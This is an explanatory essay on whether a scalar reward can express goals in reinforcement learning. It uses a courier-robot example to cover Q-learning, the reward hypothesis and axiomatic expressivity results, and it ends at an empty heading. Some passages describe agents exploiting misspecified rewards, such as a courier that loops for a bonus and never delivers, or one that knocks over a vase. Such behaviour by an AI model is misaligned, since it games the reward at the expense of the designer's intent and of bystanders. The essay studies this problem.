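# Scalar Reward in Reinforcement Learning: What It Can Refer To, How Agents Take Goals, and How They Form Sub-goals

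## How reinforcement learning works, and three ways a single number can limit it

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns how to act by trial and error. The program, or agent, tries something and receives a number, which is higher when things are going better. Over many tries, it shifts towards whatever brings higher numbers. Programs have learned to play backgammon and Atari games this way, and simulated robots have learned to walk. The number is called the scalar reward ("scalar" means a single number rather than a list), and in the standard set-up the designer uses it to convey what the agent should achieve. People have long disputed whether one number is enough for that, and the dispute is confusing because "enough" can mean at least three different things.

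### The parts of the problem

Most researchers use the vocabulary of the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018). Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* distinguishes the agent, which chooses actions, from the environment, which is everything else, usually including a robot's own motors and sensors. At each step the agent picks an action, and the environment returns a new state and a reward. The reward function, the rule that computes the reward, is also part of the environment because it defines the task, so the agent must not be able to change it at will.

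For example, a courier robot might work in a corridor of five rooms, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It can move one room left or right, but if it tries to move left from room 1, it stays there. Entering room 5 earns a reward of +1 and ends the run. Every other move earns 0.

The state is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next. For the courier, the state is just the room number. An observation is the information the agent receives, which can be less than the full state. For example, if the courier has only a camera, and rooms 2, 3 and 4 look alike, it cannot tell from a single picture which of them it is in. A policy is the agent's rule for choosing actions, such as "always move right" or "toss a coin".

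The agent's aim is a high return, which is the sum of the rewards still to come. Later rewards usually count for less:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

Here R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (gamma) is the discount, a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, a reward that arrives on the second move is multiplied by 0.9 and one on the third by 0.81. The value function gives the return an agent can expect from each state, and it depends on the policy. For a courier that always moves right, room 4 is worth 1, room 3 is worth 0.9, room 2 is worth 0.81 and room 1 is worth 0.729. For a courier that tosses a coin at every step, room 4 is worth only about 0.71 and room 1 about 0.27, because it takes longer on average to reach the +1.

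Without the discount, a courier that dawdles for an hour and one that goes straight to room 5 both get a return of exactly 1, so nothing favours the direct route. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has an exercise in which a designer gives a maze robot +1 for escaping and 0 otherwise, adds up the rewards without discounting, and finds that the robot never gets better at escaping. In mazes, designers often give the robot a reward of −1 for every step before it escapes, so that faster escapes get higher returns.

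### Learning from the reward

The courier does not start out with these values. It has to estimate them, and one well-known way to do so is Q-learning, which Chris Watkins introduced in 1989. The agent keeps a table with an entry Q(s, a) for every action a in every state s. The entry is its current estimate of the return from taking that action and acting as well as possible afterwards. After each move it corrects one entry:

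new Q(s, a) = old Q(s, a) + α × [r + γ × (largest Q in the next state) − old Q(s, a)]

The term in brackets is the difference between a new estimate and the old table entry. The new estimate is the reward r just received plus the discounted estimate for the state the agent has reached. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old entry. In this example, α is 0.5 and every entry starts at 0.

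On its first run the courier may wander a good deal, and every correction comes to nothing until it steps from room 4 into room 5. Then the entry for moving right from room 4 becomes 0 + 0.5 × [1 + 0 − 0] = 0.5. Suppose the next run goes straight down the corridor. Leaving room 3 earns no reward, but the courier lands in a room whose best entry is now 0.5, so the entry for moving right from room 3 becomes 0 + 0.5 × [0 + 0.9 × 0.5 − 0] = 0.225. With more straight runs the entries for moving right develop like this:

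| After run | Room 1 | Room 2 | Room 3 | Room 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.101 | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| 4 | 0.046 | 0.253 | 0.619 | 0.938 |
| In the long run | 0.729 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

The effect of the reward moves back one room per run, so it reaches room 1 only on the fourth run. Other methods are faster. In a grid-world example from Sutton and Barto, a one-step method strengthens only the last move before the reward, while a ten-step method strengthens the last ten moves from the same run, including any detours. Q-learning's estimates do eventually converge on the correct values, provided the agent keeps trying every action in every state and the learning rate meets some technical conditions.

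No one tells the courier to go right. The feedback in reinforcement learning evaluates the action taken but doesn't give the correct one, which Sutton and Barto consider the most important difference from other kinds of learning. In supervised learning, the more common kind, a teacher supplies the answer, so the training data would contain the pair "room 3, go right". The courier instead gets a 0 whether it moves left or right from room 3.

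An agent that receives only a score for each action it takes has to try actions other than the one that currently looks best, because one of them may be better. Sutton and Barto tested this on 2,000 randomly generated problems, each a choice among ten actions with noisy rewards, and let the agent choose 1,000 times in each. An agent that always took the action with the highest average reward so far found the best action in only about a third of the problems. In the rest, its first samples of the best action gave low rewards, and it never tried that action again. It averaged a reward of about 1 per step, when about 1.55 was possible. An agent that chose at random a tenth of the time did clearly better in the long run.

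### The two roles of reward

The reward hypothesis holds that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a scalar reward. Taha, in *Unraveling the reward hypothesis*, dates it to Richard Sutton in 2004. Some goals are easy to express this way. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a 2025 lecture for Edinburgh students, Herrmann, Abel and Albrecht give a reward of 1 for reaching a target state and +1 or −1 for winning or losing at chess. For managing an investment portfolio, they put only a question mark. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists the hypothesis as one of three implicit assumptions that it says the field should relax.

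Any judgement on the hypothesis has to separate two roles of reward. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, credit the distinction to Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*: reward defines the task the agent should learn to solve, and it also provides the "bread crumbs" that help the agent learn to solve it. The courier's +1 defines the task adequately but gives the courier little help in learning it. A courier that starts in room 1 and chooses each move by coin toss needs 20 moves on average to reach room 5, and until then all its entries stay at 0.

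Now suppose every move earns a reward of −1, with no discount and no prize at the end. The best policy is still to always move right, but the courier learns differently. After the first move, that move's entry falls to −0.5, so a courier that picks the move with the highest entry will then choose moves it has not tried yet.

Bread crumbs can also spoil the reward's definition of the goal. Suppose the designer goes back to the original reward and adds a bonus of 0.5 for entering room 4. From room 4, the courier can now finish for a return of 1, or repeatedly step back to room 3 and in again for a return of 0.45 + 0.45 × 0.81 + 0.45 × 0.81² + …, or about 2.37. The best policy is therefore never to deliver, as it is with any bonus above roughly 0.21. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* warns that a chess program rewarded for taking pieces might find a way to take them even if it loses the game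 as a result. Sutton and Barto would leave the reward alone and put the hint into the agent's initial value estimates, where experience can correct it if it is bad. For the courier, this means starting the table with higher entries for moving right.

Despite that advice, a reward that differs from the designer's goal sometimes works better. An agent has limited computing power, senses and time, and Sutton and Barto describe experiments in which an agent under such limits came closer to the designer's goal by learning to pursue a different one. In their example from nature, animals cannot directly assess the nutritional value of most foods, so they evolved to seek certain tastes, which works well enough until the food supply changes.

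### Three limits that are easy to confuse

Some preferences cannot be captured by a single number. Suppose that the courier works among people and its owner always puts fewer collisions first, using deliveries only to break ties. Give a collision −1,000 and a delivery +1. A courier that maximises the expected sum will still take a delivery that carries a one-in-2,000 risk of a collision, because the expected penalty is 0.5 and the gain is 1. A bigger penalty lowers the break-even risk, but never to zero. The problem comes from adding up the numbers, since the sensors work perfectly and the owner is clear about what she wants. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) work out exactly which conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold, and one of them is that such break-even points exist. Abel and colleagues prove a related result, that some tasks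 cannot be captured by any Markov reward, meaning a reward that depends only on the latest step.

A reward function can also lack information it needs. The courier is supposed to bring a parcel, but its reward depends only on the room number, so a courier that dropped the parcel in room 2 still gets +1 in room 5. A single number can express the task "arrive with the parcel", but the reward function needs another input, such as the reading of a scale under the cargo tray. The source of the reward matters here because an outside observer may have access to facts that the agent's sensors miss. Bowling and colleagues note that the "received" signal in Sutton's wording could be one that the agent can compute from its own observations, or one that an outside observer provides.

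Even a correct reward can give the learner little information. If we add the scale and ignore collisions, the courier's reward states the task correctly and is computed from the right variables, but it is still 0 on every move before the first delivery. In a corridor of 100 rooms, the coin-tossing courier would need 9,900 moves on average to get its first +1. Marvin Minsky described this in 1961 as the "plateau problem". When the reward does come, it is one number for a long string of moves and doesn't show which of them produced it. Herrmann and colleagues list this problem, known as credit assignment, among the main challenges of the field.

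Distinguishing these three limits is useful because each needs a different fix. Putting a scale under the tray does not help an owner who refuses to trade safety for deliveries, or a courier that has not yet found room 5. Someone who watches a robot fail to learn a task may conclude that reward cannot express the task, when the robot has never received the reward.

### Rewards, goal descriptions and sub-goals

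Calling all of these "the goal", as people often do, is imprecise, as the courier shows. Its reward is a number that arrives after a move. Its table holds eight estimates, for two actions in each of four rooms, which together make it move right. No entry has the form "get to room 5". If the owner wants a parcel in room 2 tomorrow, she can't enter that request in the table. She has to change the reward function and let the courier learn again.

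A goal description is an input, available before the agent acts, that specifies what the agent should achieve, such as "room 5" today and "room 2" tomorrow. To use one, the courier needs a policy that takes into account both the description and its own position (a goal-conditioned policy). Someone also has to provide an achievement test, a procedure that decides whether the courier has achieved the goal. The test for "room 2" only has to compare two room numbers, but "leave the parcel somewhere safe" is much harder to test. The test can also produce a reward of 1 when the courier passes and 0 when it does not.

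A sub-goal is an intermediate goal that the agent pursues because reaching it helps with a further one. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, describes a man making breakfast through a web of linked sub-goals, such as walking to the cupboard to get the cereal and grasping a spoon to eat it. If the door to room 5 were locked and the key were in room 1, fetching the key would be a sub-goal for the courier. A high value does not make a state a sub-goal. Room 4 has a value of 1 in the original corridor, but that value predicts reward, and the courier uses it to choose one move at a time. To pursue "fetch the key" as a unit, the courier would need a way of acting that lasts several steps and a rule for when to stop, which is roughly what researchers call an option. It would also need a reason to pick the key over everything else in the corridor, and a reward of 0 on every move before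 room 5 does not provide one.

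## Which tasks a single number can express

A designer can know exactly what she wants and still find no reward function that conveys it. Abel and colleagues prove this using a setup in which Alice decides on a task and then looks for a reward function that will make Bob, a reward-maximising agent, pursue it. Abel and colleagues ask only whether the returns rank Bob's possible behaviours as Alice would, not how long Bob takes to learn.

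### What counts as a task

If the task is just one desired policy, Alice can easily express it by giving Bob a reward of 1 whenever he does what that policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. Skalse and Abate, in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, consider this definition of a task too weak. In a complex environment a learner rarely finds the best policy, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies correctly. Abel and colleagues make a similar point with a textbook puzzle, a four-by-three grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another. "Reach the goal as quickly as possible" picks out the best behaviour but doesn't specify whether walking into the fire is worse than standing still.

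They allow Alice three richer kinds of task:

- A set of acceptable policies. Every policy in the set has to earn a higher return than every policy outside it.
- An ordering of policies, for example into great, good and terrible. Alice may leave some pairs unranked.
- An ordering of trajectories, where a trajectory is the record of a run of fixed length. Alice might want Bob to reach the goal safely within thirty steps or, failing that, to reach a halfway point within twenty.

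For each kind, they prove that some tasks have no Markov reward. Two states and two actions are enough for the proof.

### A proof by addition

Suppose the courier now shuttles forever between two rooms, A and B, through either a north or a south passage, both carpeted. The owner wants the carpets to wear evenly, so the courier should go out by one passage and come back by the other. She doesn't care which one it uses on the way out. In Abel and colleagues' terms, the acceptable policies are those that choose a different action in each state.

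A Markov reward can attach a number to each of four moves: leaving A by the north or south passage, and leaving B by the north or south passage. With a discount of 0.9 and a start in room A, the moves out of A count for 1 + 0.81 + 0.66 + …, or 5.26 in total, and the moves out of B for 4.74. The four possible policies therefore have these returns:

| Policy | Return |
|---|---|
| Out north, back south (wanted) | 5.26 × A-north + 4.74 × B-south |
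| Out south, back north (wanted) | 5.26 × A-south + 4.74 × B-north |
| North both ways (unwanted) | 5.26 × A-north + 4.74 × B-north |
| South both ways (unwanted) | 5.26 × A-south + 4.74 × B-south |

The returns of the two wanted policies add up to the same total as those of the two unwanted ones, whatever the four rewards are. If both wanted policies earned more than both unwanted ones, the wanted total would be higher, so no Markov reward expresses the task. Abel and colleagues add that changing the discount or where the actions lead would not help.

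Whether a reward can express a task also depends on what "acceptable" means. Suppose the owner instead rules out only going south both ways. If she gives a reward of 1 for each use of the north passage, the three acceptable policies earn 10, 5.26 and 4.74, and the forbidden one earns 0. This works if the acceptable policies only have to beat the forbidden one. If she wants all three to be equally good, again no reward works, because when three of the returns are equal, the fourth must equal them too.

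A larger example is a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. The only acceptable policies are "always up", "always down", "always left" and "always right". Changing the action in one cell at a time can turn any policy into a best policy without the return ever falling. If "always left" is a best policy and the robot starts from "always up", the first change gives a policy that moves up in every cell but one. Alice does not accept this policy, but its return is at least as high as that of "always up", which she does accept.

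Abel and colleagues also give another kind of example. A courier that starts in room 3 of the original corridor and always moves right never enters room 1. Suppose Alice accepts the policy "right in every room" and rejects "right in every room except room 1". Both policies produce the same runs, so every reward function gives them the same returns.

### Finding the reward, or showing there is none

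Alice doesn't have to look for such proofs by hand. The return of a policy is a weighted sum of the rewards, and the weights depend only on how often and how early the policy takes each action in each state. Her demands are therefore linear inequalities in the unknown rewards, and a standard method called linear programming can solve them efficiently. The algorithm of Abel and colleagues looks for the rewards that put the acceptable policies ahead by the largest margin. It outputs those rewards if the margin is positive and otherwise reports that none exist.

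With the carpets, "out north, back south" has to beat "north both ways" by at least the margin, and "out south, back north" has to beat "south both ways" by at least the margin. Adding these inequalities shows that twice the margin is at most 0, so the margin cannot be positive. In larger problems, the program only has to compare acceptable policies with unacceptable ones that differ from one of them in a single action, because any path of improvements into the acceptable set from outside has to pass through such a neighbour.

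The method requires that rewards can take any value. If Alice may use only a few values, such as 0 and 1, the problem becomes NP-hard, so no known method is fast in every case. She also needs to know Bob's environment. Abel and colleagues describe two worlds with the same two rooms and two buttons, one for staying and one for switching rooms, but the buttons are swapped in the second world. The task "press the first button in room 1 and the second in room 2" means living in room 1 in one world and in room 2 in the other. If the reward can depend only on the room, each world has a reward that works, but no single reward works in both.

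To find out how common inexpressible tasks are, Abel and colleagues generated random tasks in small environments, usually with four states and three actions. For each data point, they drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies and ran the algorithm on each. In nearly all settings, some tasks had no suitable reward. Fewer tasks had one when the sets contained more policies, and also when the policies in a set differed more from one another. This fits the argument about the grid robot, since more unwanted policies lie between policies that are far apart. Because the sets were random rather than sampled from what people want robots to do, the experiment doesn't measure how often real designers will run into the problem.

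A second experiment used the algorithm to design a reward for the grid with the fire. The robot slips sideways 35% of the time, and the two acceptable policies are extremely cautious. Under both, a robot next to the fire makes a safe move and relies on slipping to make progress. Q-learning soon found one of these policies when trained on the designed reward. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

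### Five conditions on a goal

Counterexamples show that the reward hypothesis fails for some tasks, and Bowling and colleagues set out to find exactly which tasks it holds for. They start from what the owner wants to happen, before anyone has specified an environment or a policy. A history is a sequence of observation-action pairs, and a prospect is a set of possible histories with their probabilities. They define a goal as the owner's ranking of prospects. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the owner always prefers the prospect it produces.

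They prove that a Markov reward can represent such a ranking if and only if the ranking meets five conditions, or axioms. The first four come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who used them in the 1940s to work out when a rational person maximises expected utility.

| Axiom | What it requires of the owner |
|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two prospects, she prefers one or is indifferent between them. |
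| Transitivity | If she prefers X to Y and Y to Z, she prefers X to Z. |
| Independence | If she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble between X and Z to a gamble between Y and Z at the same odds. |
| Continuity | If she ranks X above Y and Y above Z, some gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to her as Y. |
| Temporal γ-indifference | If the same step comes before X and before Y, the strength of her preference between them changes by a factor γ, from 0 to 1, that depends only on that step. |

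The last axiom relies on strengths of preference, which a ranking of outcomes does not include but choices between gambles can reveal. If the owner is indifferent between an even gamble on W or Z and an even gamble on X or Y, then she prefers W to X exactly as strongly as she prefers Y to Z. Bowling and colleagues write the axiom entirely in terms of such gambles, so it does not assume the numbers it is supposed to deliver.

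Given all five axioms, each history h has a utility u(h), and putting a step t in front of it changes the utility in a simple way:

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h)

Here t·h is the history that begins with step t and continues with h, r(t) is the reward for step t, and γ(t) is its discount. For a history of three steps, the formula gives r₁ + γ₁r₂ + γ₁γ₂r₃, which is the usual return except that each step may have its own discount. For the courier in the corridor, the step into room 5 has a discount of 0 because nothing after it counts.

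The proof in this direction starts from the first four axioms, which provide a utility for which the value of a gamble is the average of the utilities of its outcomes. We can set the utility of the empty history, in which nothing has happened, to 0 and define r(t) as the utility of the single step t. By the fifth axiom, putting t in front of both h and the empty history multiplies the difference between their utilities by γ(t), so u(t·h) − r(t) = γ(t) × (u(h) − 0), which is the formula. A later revision of the paper links to a version of the theorem in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof.

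The first four axioms are enough for some kind of scalar reward. At each step, the designer can set the reward to the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. But this reward may depend on everything that has happened since the start, and Bowling and colleagues note that an agent or observer with limited memory might be unable to compute it. The fifth axiom guarantees that the reward can be computed from the latest step alone.

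### What the counterexamples violate

Alice ranks two policies differently although they differ only in a room the courier never enters, and so lead to exactly the same events. Her ranking conflicts with the assumption that a policy's value depends only on the histories it produces, but it doesn't violate any of the axioms. The assumption seems reasonable for a delivery robot. Someone who cares what the robot would have done in room 1 can start some runs there, so that the difference shows up in the histories.

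The carpet task breaks the fifth axiom. The owner prefers that the courier come back by whichever passage, north or south, it didn't use on the way out, so the first step reverses her preference between the same two ways back. Under the axiom, an earlier step can weaken or remove a preference but can't reverse it, because γ is never negative.

Adding memory to the state fixes this. The state becomes the room the courier is in and the passage it last used, and the reward is 1 whenever the courier takes the other passage. Going round in either direction now gives 0 on the first move and 1 on every later move, for a return of 9, while using the same passage both ways gives 0. The reward is still a single number that depends only on the latest step, but the step now includes what the owner cares about. The same change works for the robot that should keep moving in one direction, if the state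 includes its previous move. The designer's equipment can hold the memory instead of the robot, since a designer may observe more than the agent does.

So the carpet task shows only that the reward was computed from too little information, not that a single number can't express the task. Adding one remembered passage to the two rooms fixes this with four states, but a task that depends on the whole history needs a state that contains the whole history. Abel and colleagues give this as one reason for studying Markov rewards, because the number of possible histories grows so fast with their length that learning from them may not be realistic.

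### The dispute over "reward is enough"

Most people who doubt the reward hypothesis are thinking of conflicting aims such as speed and safety, which more memory does not seem to reconcile. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021) prompted public discussion of these doubts by defending scalar reward in very broad terms. It proposes that intelligence and all its abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. In its example, a squirrel only has to keep its hunger down, but to do so it must recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them and mislead other squirrels about the location. The paper also cites AlphaZero, a program that learned Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, and discovered new openings and ways of balancing influence against territory.

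Silver and colleagues stress that this claim differs from the reward hypothesis, because it concerns the abilities an agent acquires by pursuing a reward rather than the goals a reward can express. They still rely on a scalar reward, which they maintain can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and attitudes to risk.

In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) agree that a scalar reward can produce learning and imitation, but they object to the weighted combinations. Suppose the courier has three possible routines. The first scores 10 for deliveries and 0 for quiet, the second scores 0 and 10, and the third scores 4 and 4. With a weight of w on deliveries and 1 − w on quiet, the first two earn 10w and 10 − 10w, so at least one of them always earns 5 or more, while the third always earns 4. An owner who wants a tolerable amount of both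 on any given day would choose the third routine, although no weighting gives it the highest score.

The phrase "on any given day" matters because an owner who cares only about averages has a better option than the compromise. The courier can toss a coin each morning to choose between the two extreme routines, which averages 5 on each measure and beats the compromise on both. Weighted sums therefore fail most seriously when the outcome of each run matters or when the courier may not randomise.

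Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects only for reproductive success, but the animals it has produced have several drives, and the relative value of food and water changes as an animal gets hungry or thirsty. A scalar reward function can reflect such changes by taking hunger as an input and giving more reward for food when hunger is high. The biological evidence shows how brains are organised, but it doesn't show that a scalar could not do the same job.

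Their practical arguments are stronger. An agent that keeps separate estimates for deliveries and quiet can adjust at once when the owner changes her mind about how much each matters, but an agent that has only received the weighted sum has to learn again. In a forum post on the same dispute, Vamplew, Foale and Dazeley add that some combinations, such as "as many deliveries as possible, provided that total noise stays below a limit", depend on totals that are final only at the end of a run. If someone outside the agent combines the objectives, the agent gets a reward of 0 until then. They concede that handling several rewards takes more computation and that the algorithms are less mature. They also recall that Sutton said "there is no such thing as a multiobjective problem" in response to a talk they gave in 2015.

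Skalse and Abate settle the mathematical part of this disagreement. They consider an agent with several reward functions and a rule for ranking policies by their expected returns, and prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce the ranking only if a weighted sum of the original rewards does. A single Markov reward therefore cannot express strict priorities, maximising the lowest return, counting how many returns reach a threshold, or maximising one return subject to a minimum for another, except in special cases where the rule makes no real use of the several rewards.

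Several rewards can express some sets of acceptable policies that a single reward cannot. Miura (2023), in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward*, gives each policy several returns and accepts it if every return reaches its own threshold. Two rewards are enough for the carpet problem. Each use of the south passage earns +1 on the first reward and −1 on the second, and the thresholds of 2 and −8 require some use of the passage but not too much. Taking the south passage both ways scores 10 and −10, which fails the second threshold. Taking the north passage both ways scores 0 and 0, which fails the first. The wanted policies score about 5 and −5 and pass both.

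The method works for any set of deterministic policies, as long as Alice doesn't try to separate policies that behave identically. It needs at most one reward for each policy she wants to exclude. Geometrically, each policy is a point, and a reward with a threshold is a straight cut. The four carpet policies lie at the corners of a rectangle, with the two she wants diagonally opposite each other, so one cut can't separate those two from the others, but two parallel cuts can.

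### Strict priorities

An owner who puts avoiding collisions first and uses deliveries only to break ties has a lexicographic goal, named after the way dictionaries order words by the first letter and then the second. Her goal violates continuity because no gamble between a delivery and a collision is exactly as good to her as a safe day without deliveries.

In a fixed building where the courier cannot randomise, a large enough penalty for collisions does produce the ranking she wants. The courier has only finitely many policies, so there is a smallest nonzero difference in risk between them, and a large enough penalty makes even that difference decisive. The result of Skalse and Abate also covers policies that randomise, and the difference in risk between those can be arbitrarily small.

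Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that preferences that satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, but not continuity, can always be represented by a list of utilities in strict order of priority. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) extends this result to agents that act over time. The formula is the one Bowling and colleagues found, except that the reward is a list of numbers and the discount is a matrix. The paper also identifies a simple condition, "Safety First", that requires exactly two numbers. It applies when one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a prospect worse than every safe prospect. The agent then ranks prospects by the probability of staying safe, and compares expected reward only when those probabilities are equal.

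In their example, an agent in one position gives up a high reward because the other direction is safer. In another position, where both directions are equally safe, it goes for the reward. The best policies for such goals share many convenient properties with the best policies for a scalar reward.

Few owners would want a courier with strict priorities, though. If every trip carries a tiny risk of collision and staying in the charging dock carries none, the courier will never leave the dock. Anyone who would send it out anyway is willing to trade some safety for deliveries, and therefore has a break-even point.

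### Limits on an average

A more common way to handle safety is to earn as much as possible while keeping expected harm below a set level, which researchers call a constrained problem. Bowling and colleagues show with a two-move example that such goals can violate both independence and continuity. Suppose that on each move the courier can go left (L) through a crowded hall, which earns 2 and loses one point of safety, or right (R) by a detour, which earns nothing and adds one point of safety. The owner wants to maximize expected earnings while keeping expected safety at or above 0.

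| Moves | Earnings | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| LL | 4 | −2 |
| LR | 2 | 0 |
| RL | 2 | 0 |
| RR | 0 | 2 |

The owner prefers an even gamble between RL and RR to the certainty of LL, because the gamble is within the limit, averaging 1 in earnings and 1 in safety, and LL is not. Suppose both options are changed in the same way, so that with probability one half the courier does RR instead. The first option then averages 0.5 in earnings and 1.5 in safety. The second becomes an even gamble between LL and RR, which averages 2 in earnings and exactly 0 in safety. It is now within the limit and earns more than the first, so the owner's preference reverses, which violates independence.

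Her preferences violate continuity. She ranks LR above RR and RR above LL, so continuity requires some gamble between LR and LL to be exactly as good as RR. No such gamble exists, because any chance of LL brings the average safety below 0 and makes the gamble worse than RR, while LR for certain is better than RR.

Rejecting the independence axiom is not enough to defend constrained goals, because they also violate a weaker axiom that is much harder to reject. Bowling and colleagues propose this axiom, Sequential Consistency, which requires that the best way to continue not depend on alternative pasts that never happened. Suppose the courier follows the gamble between LL and RR, and today the coin selects LL. The courier goes through the crowded hall twice, which the owner would have forbidden if she had considered today on its own. Her only justification for allowing it is that the coin might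 have selected RR.

How much this matters depends on what the limit is for. If it is a budget, such as a yearly allowance of electricity, the owner cares about the average, and a frugal day makes up for a wasteful one. But for the people in the hall, a day on which the courier takes the detour does not make up for a day on which it doesn't.

### Risk

Many people would rather have 5 for certain than an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists describe this with a utility that rises more and more slowly as the amount grows, such as the square root. The certain 5 then has a utility of 2.24, and the gamble has an expected utility of 1.66.

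Skalse and Abate prove that if two Markov reward functions rank all conceivable trajectories in the same order, and the discount is at least 0.5, then one return equals the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant. Replacing one Markov reward with another therefore cannot transform the return by a square root, a logarithm or any other standard risk-averse curve. This seems to contradict the claim of Silver and colleagues that a scalar can represent risk-averse utilities.

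Silver and colleagues are right if the state includes the courier's running total of coins, and Skalse and Abate are right if it doesn't. If there is no discounting and the reward for each coin is the increase in the square root of the total, the courier gets 1 for the first coin, 0.41 for the second and 0.32 for the third. These rewards add up to the square root of the final total, so a courier that maximises their expected sum is risk-averse in exactly the intended way. Each reward is a single number, but it depends on how many coins the courier already has. *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming* (2025) adapts the axioms of Bowling and colleagues to objectives that concern the whole distribution of returns.

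Some preferences can't be expressed by a scalar reward even with added memory. Suppose the owner scores a policy by its average return minus three times the variance, a measure of how much the return fluctuates. She prefers a certain return of 1 to a certain return of 0. But an even chance of 1 or 0 has an average of 0.5 and a variance of 0.25, for a score of −0.25, so she prefers a certain 0 to an even chance of 1 or 0. Her ranking violates independence, with or without added memory.

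Some violations of independence look less foolish. *Three Dogmas* mentions the Allais paradox, in which many people prefer a guaranteed million to a gamble with an 89% chance of a million, a 10% chance of five million and a 1% chance of nothing. The same people often prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The second choice is the first with an 89% chance of a million removed from both options, so switching preferences violates independence. Bowling and colleagues reply to such evidence by distinguishing how people choose from what they would state as a goal.

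Many learning algorithms give the agent a bonus for acting unpredictably, which keeps it exploring. This bonus looks irrational under the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, which imply that tossing a coin between two options is never better than taking the better option. *Rationalizing Boltzmann Rationality* (2026) resolves this conflict by applying those axioms only to chance events in the environment. Separate axioms for choosing actions lead to the Boltzmann policy, which takes each action with a probability that rises exponentially with its value.

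### What the agent could have done

Some instructions concern what is possible rather than what happens. Skalse and Abate call these tasks modal. For example, "Always be able to get back to the start" forbids the courier from going through a door that locks behind it, but doesn't require it to go back. For any one building, the owner can write a suitable reward by listing every room from which there is a way back and penalising the others. But she has to map the building first, which is much of what she wanted the courier to learn. Skalse and Abate prove that no ordinary reward function expresses a genuinely modal task in all environments.

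The scheme of Bowling and colleagues cannot express modal tasks either, because it ranks histories, and a history records which doors the courier used but not which ones would have opened. For these tasks, the reward must also take as input a model of how the environment works.

An agent may still be able to learn a task that no Markov reward expresses. Skalse and Abate list existing algorithms for strict priorities, constraints, risk and some modal tasks. These algorithms still learn by trial and error, but they optimise something other than the expected sum of one Markov reward.

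### Values that nobody can rank

*Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* objects most strongly to completeness. Drawing on the philosopher Ruth Chang, it suggests that some values, such as happiness and justice, may have no common measure, and asks what unit one would use to compare a walk on the beach with breakfast. Bowling and colleagues point out that being unable to compare two options is different from being indifferent between them. If the owner were indifferent between a courier that delivers more and one that disturbs people less, a single extra delivery by one of them would make her prefer that one. If she is as undecided as before, she does not rank the two at all, even as equals.

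Numbers can't represent two policies as unranked, since any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. When Alice leaves two policies unranked, the linear program of Abel and colleagues places no constraint on that pair. The reward it produces will still rank them, and Bob will act on a preference that Alice never had. This may be harmless if she doesn't mind which policy he follows, but it is worse if she was undecided because the question was difficult and would have wanted Bob to ask.

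However, a courier must still go one way or the other, so even an agent with an incomplete ranking needs some rule for the cases the ranking doesn't cover. The objection from incomparable values is therefore more a reason to be careful about where the ranking comes from than a reason to think a robot could do without a complete one.

### The case for keeping the scalar

The theorem gives defenders of scalar reward a good reply to the general complaint that one number is too simple. Within the framework of Bowling and colleagues, anyone who claims that a goal has no Markov reward must say which axiom the goal violates and defend the violation. A violation of transitivity is almost impossible to defend, because a goal that ranks X above Y, Y above Z and Z above X gives an agent no best outcome to aim for. Giving up continuity leads to the courier that stays in its dock. Giving up independence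 risks plans that the owner would revoke halfway through. The fifth axiom is the easiest to give up, because enlarging the state usually makes up for the loss.

The reply works only for people who accept the framework. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, revisit both theorems and describe reward as a notation whose meaning is a preference over behaviour. A reward of 7 means nothing by itself, just as a word means nothing outside a language. Two reward functions mean the same if they rank behaviour the same way. On this view, the theorem of Bowling and colleagues shows what one notation can express, given one choice about what it is meant to describe. Abel and Ho call that choice natural but not the only one possible, and expect other choices to give other results.

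Some recent critics accept the theorem but raise other objections. *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) uses the axioms to describe how open-ended evolution differs from the pursuit of a fixed objective, without contesting the reward hypothesis on its own terms. *A Unified Theory of Compositionality, Modularity, and Interpretability in Markov Decision Processes* (2025) argues for eliminating the reward function and calls the reward hypothesis "a barrier to progress" on long, complicated games such as Zelda. A reward for finishing Zelda is easy to write down, but the paper objects that no known method can break the resulting value function into parts and solve a problem of that size, even with a perfect model of the game.

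## Which variables a reward can refer to

Suppose a vase stands in room 3, in the courier's path. The courier earns +1 for bringing the parcel to room 5 and nothing for anything else. If it drives through the vase, the +1 arrives on the second move and is worth 0.9. Going round takes an extra move, which reduces the value to 0.81. So the courier learns to knock the vase over. The owner's preferences may well satisfy every axiom of Bowling and colleagues, but she forgot to include the vase in the reward. Neth points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that obeying such axioms only ensures that an agent maximises some utility function, which could be about anything.

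Cases like this are the basis for a more general argument that a scalar reward ties an agent to a few variables chosen before training. A reward function needs inputs, and designers can supply only those they have thought of and can measure. Whatever they leave out has no weight in the reward, so the agent has no reason to look after it.

### One output, many inputs

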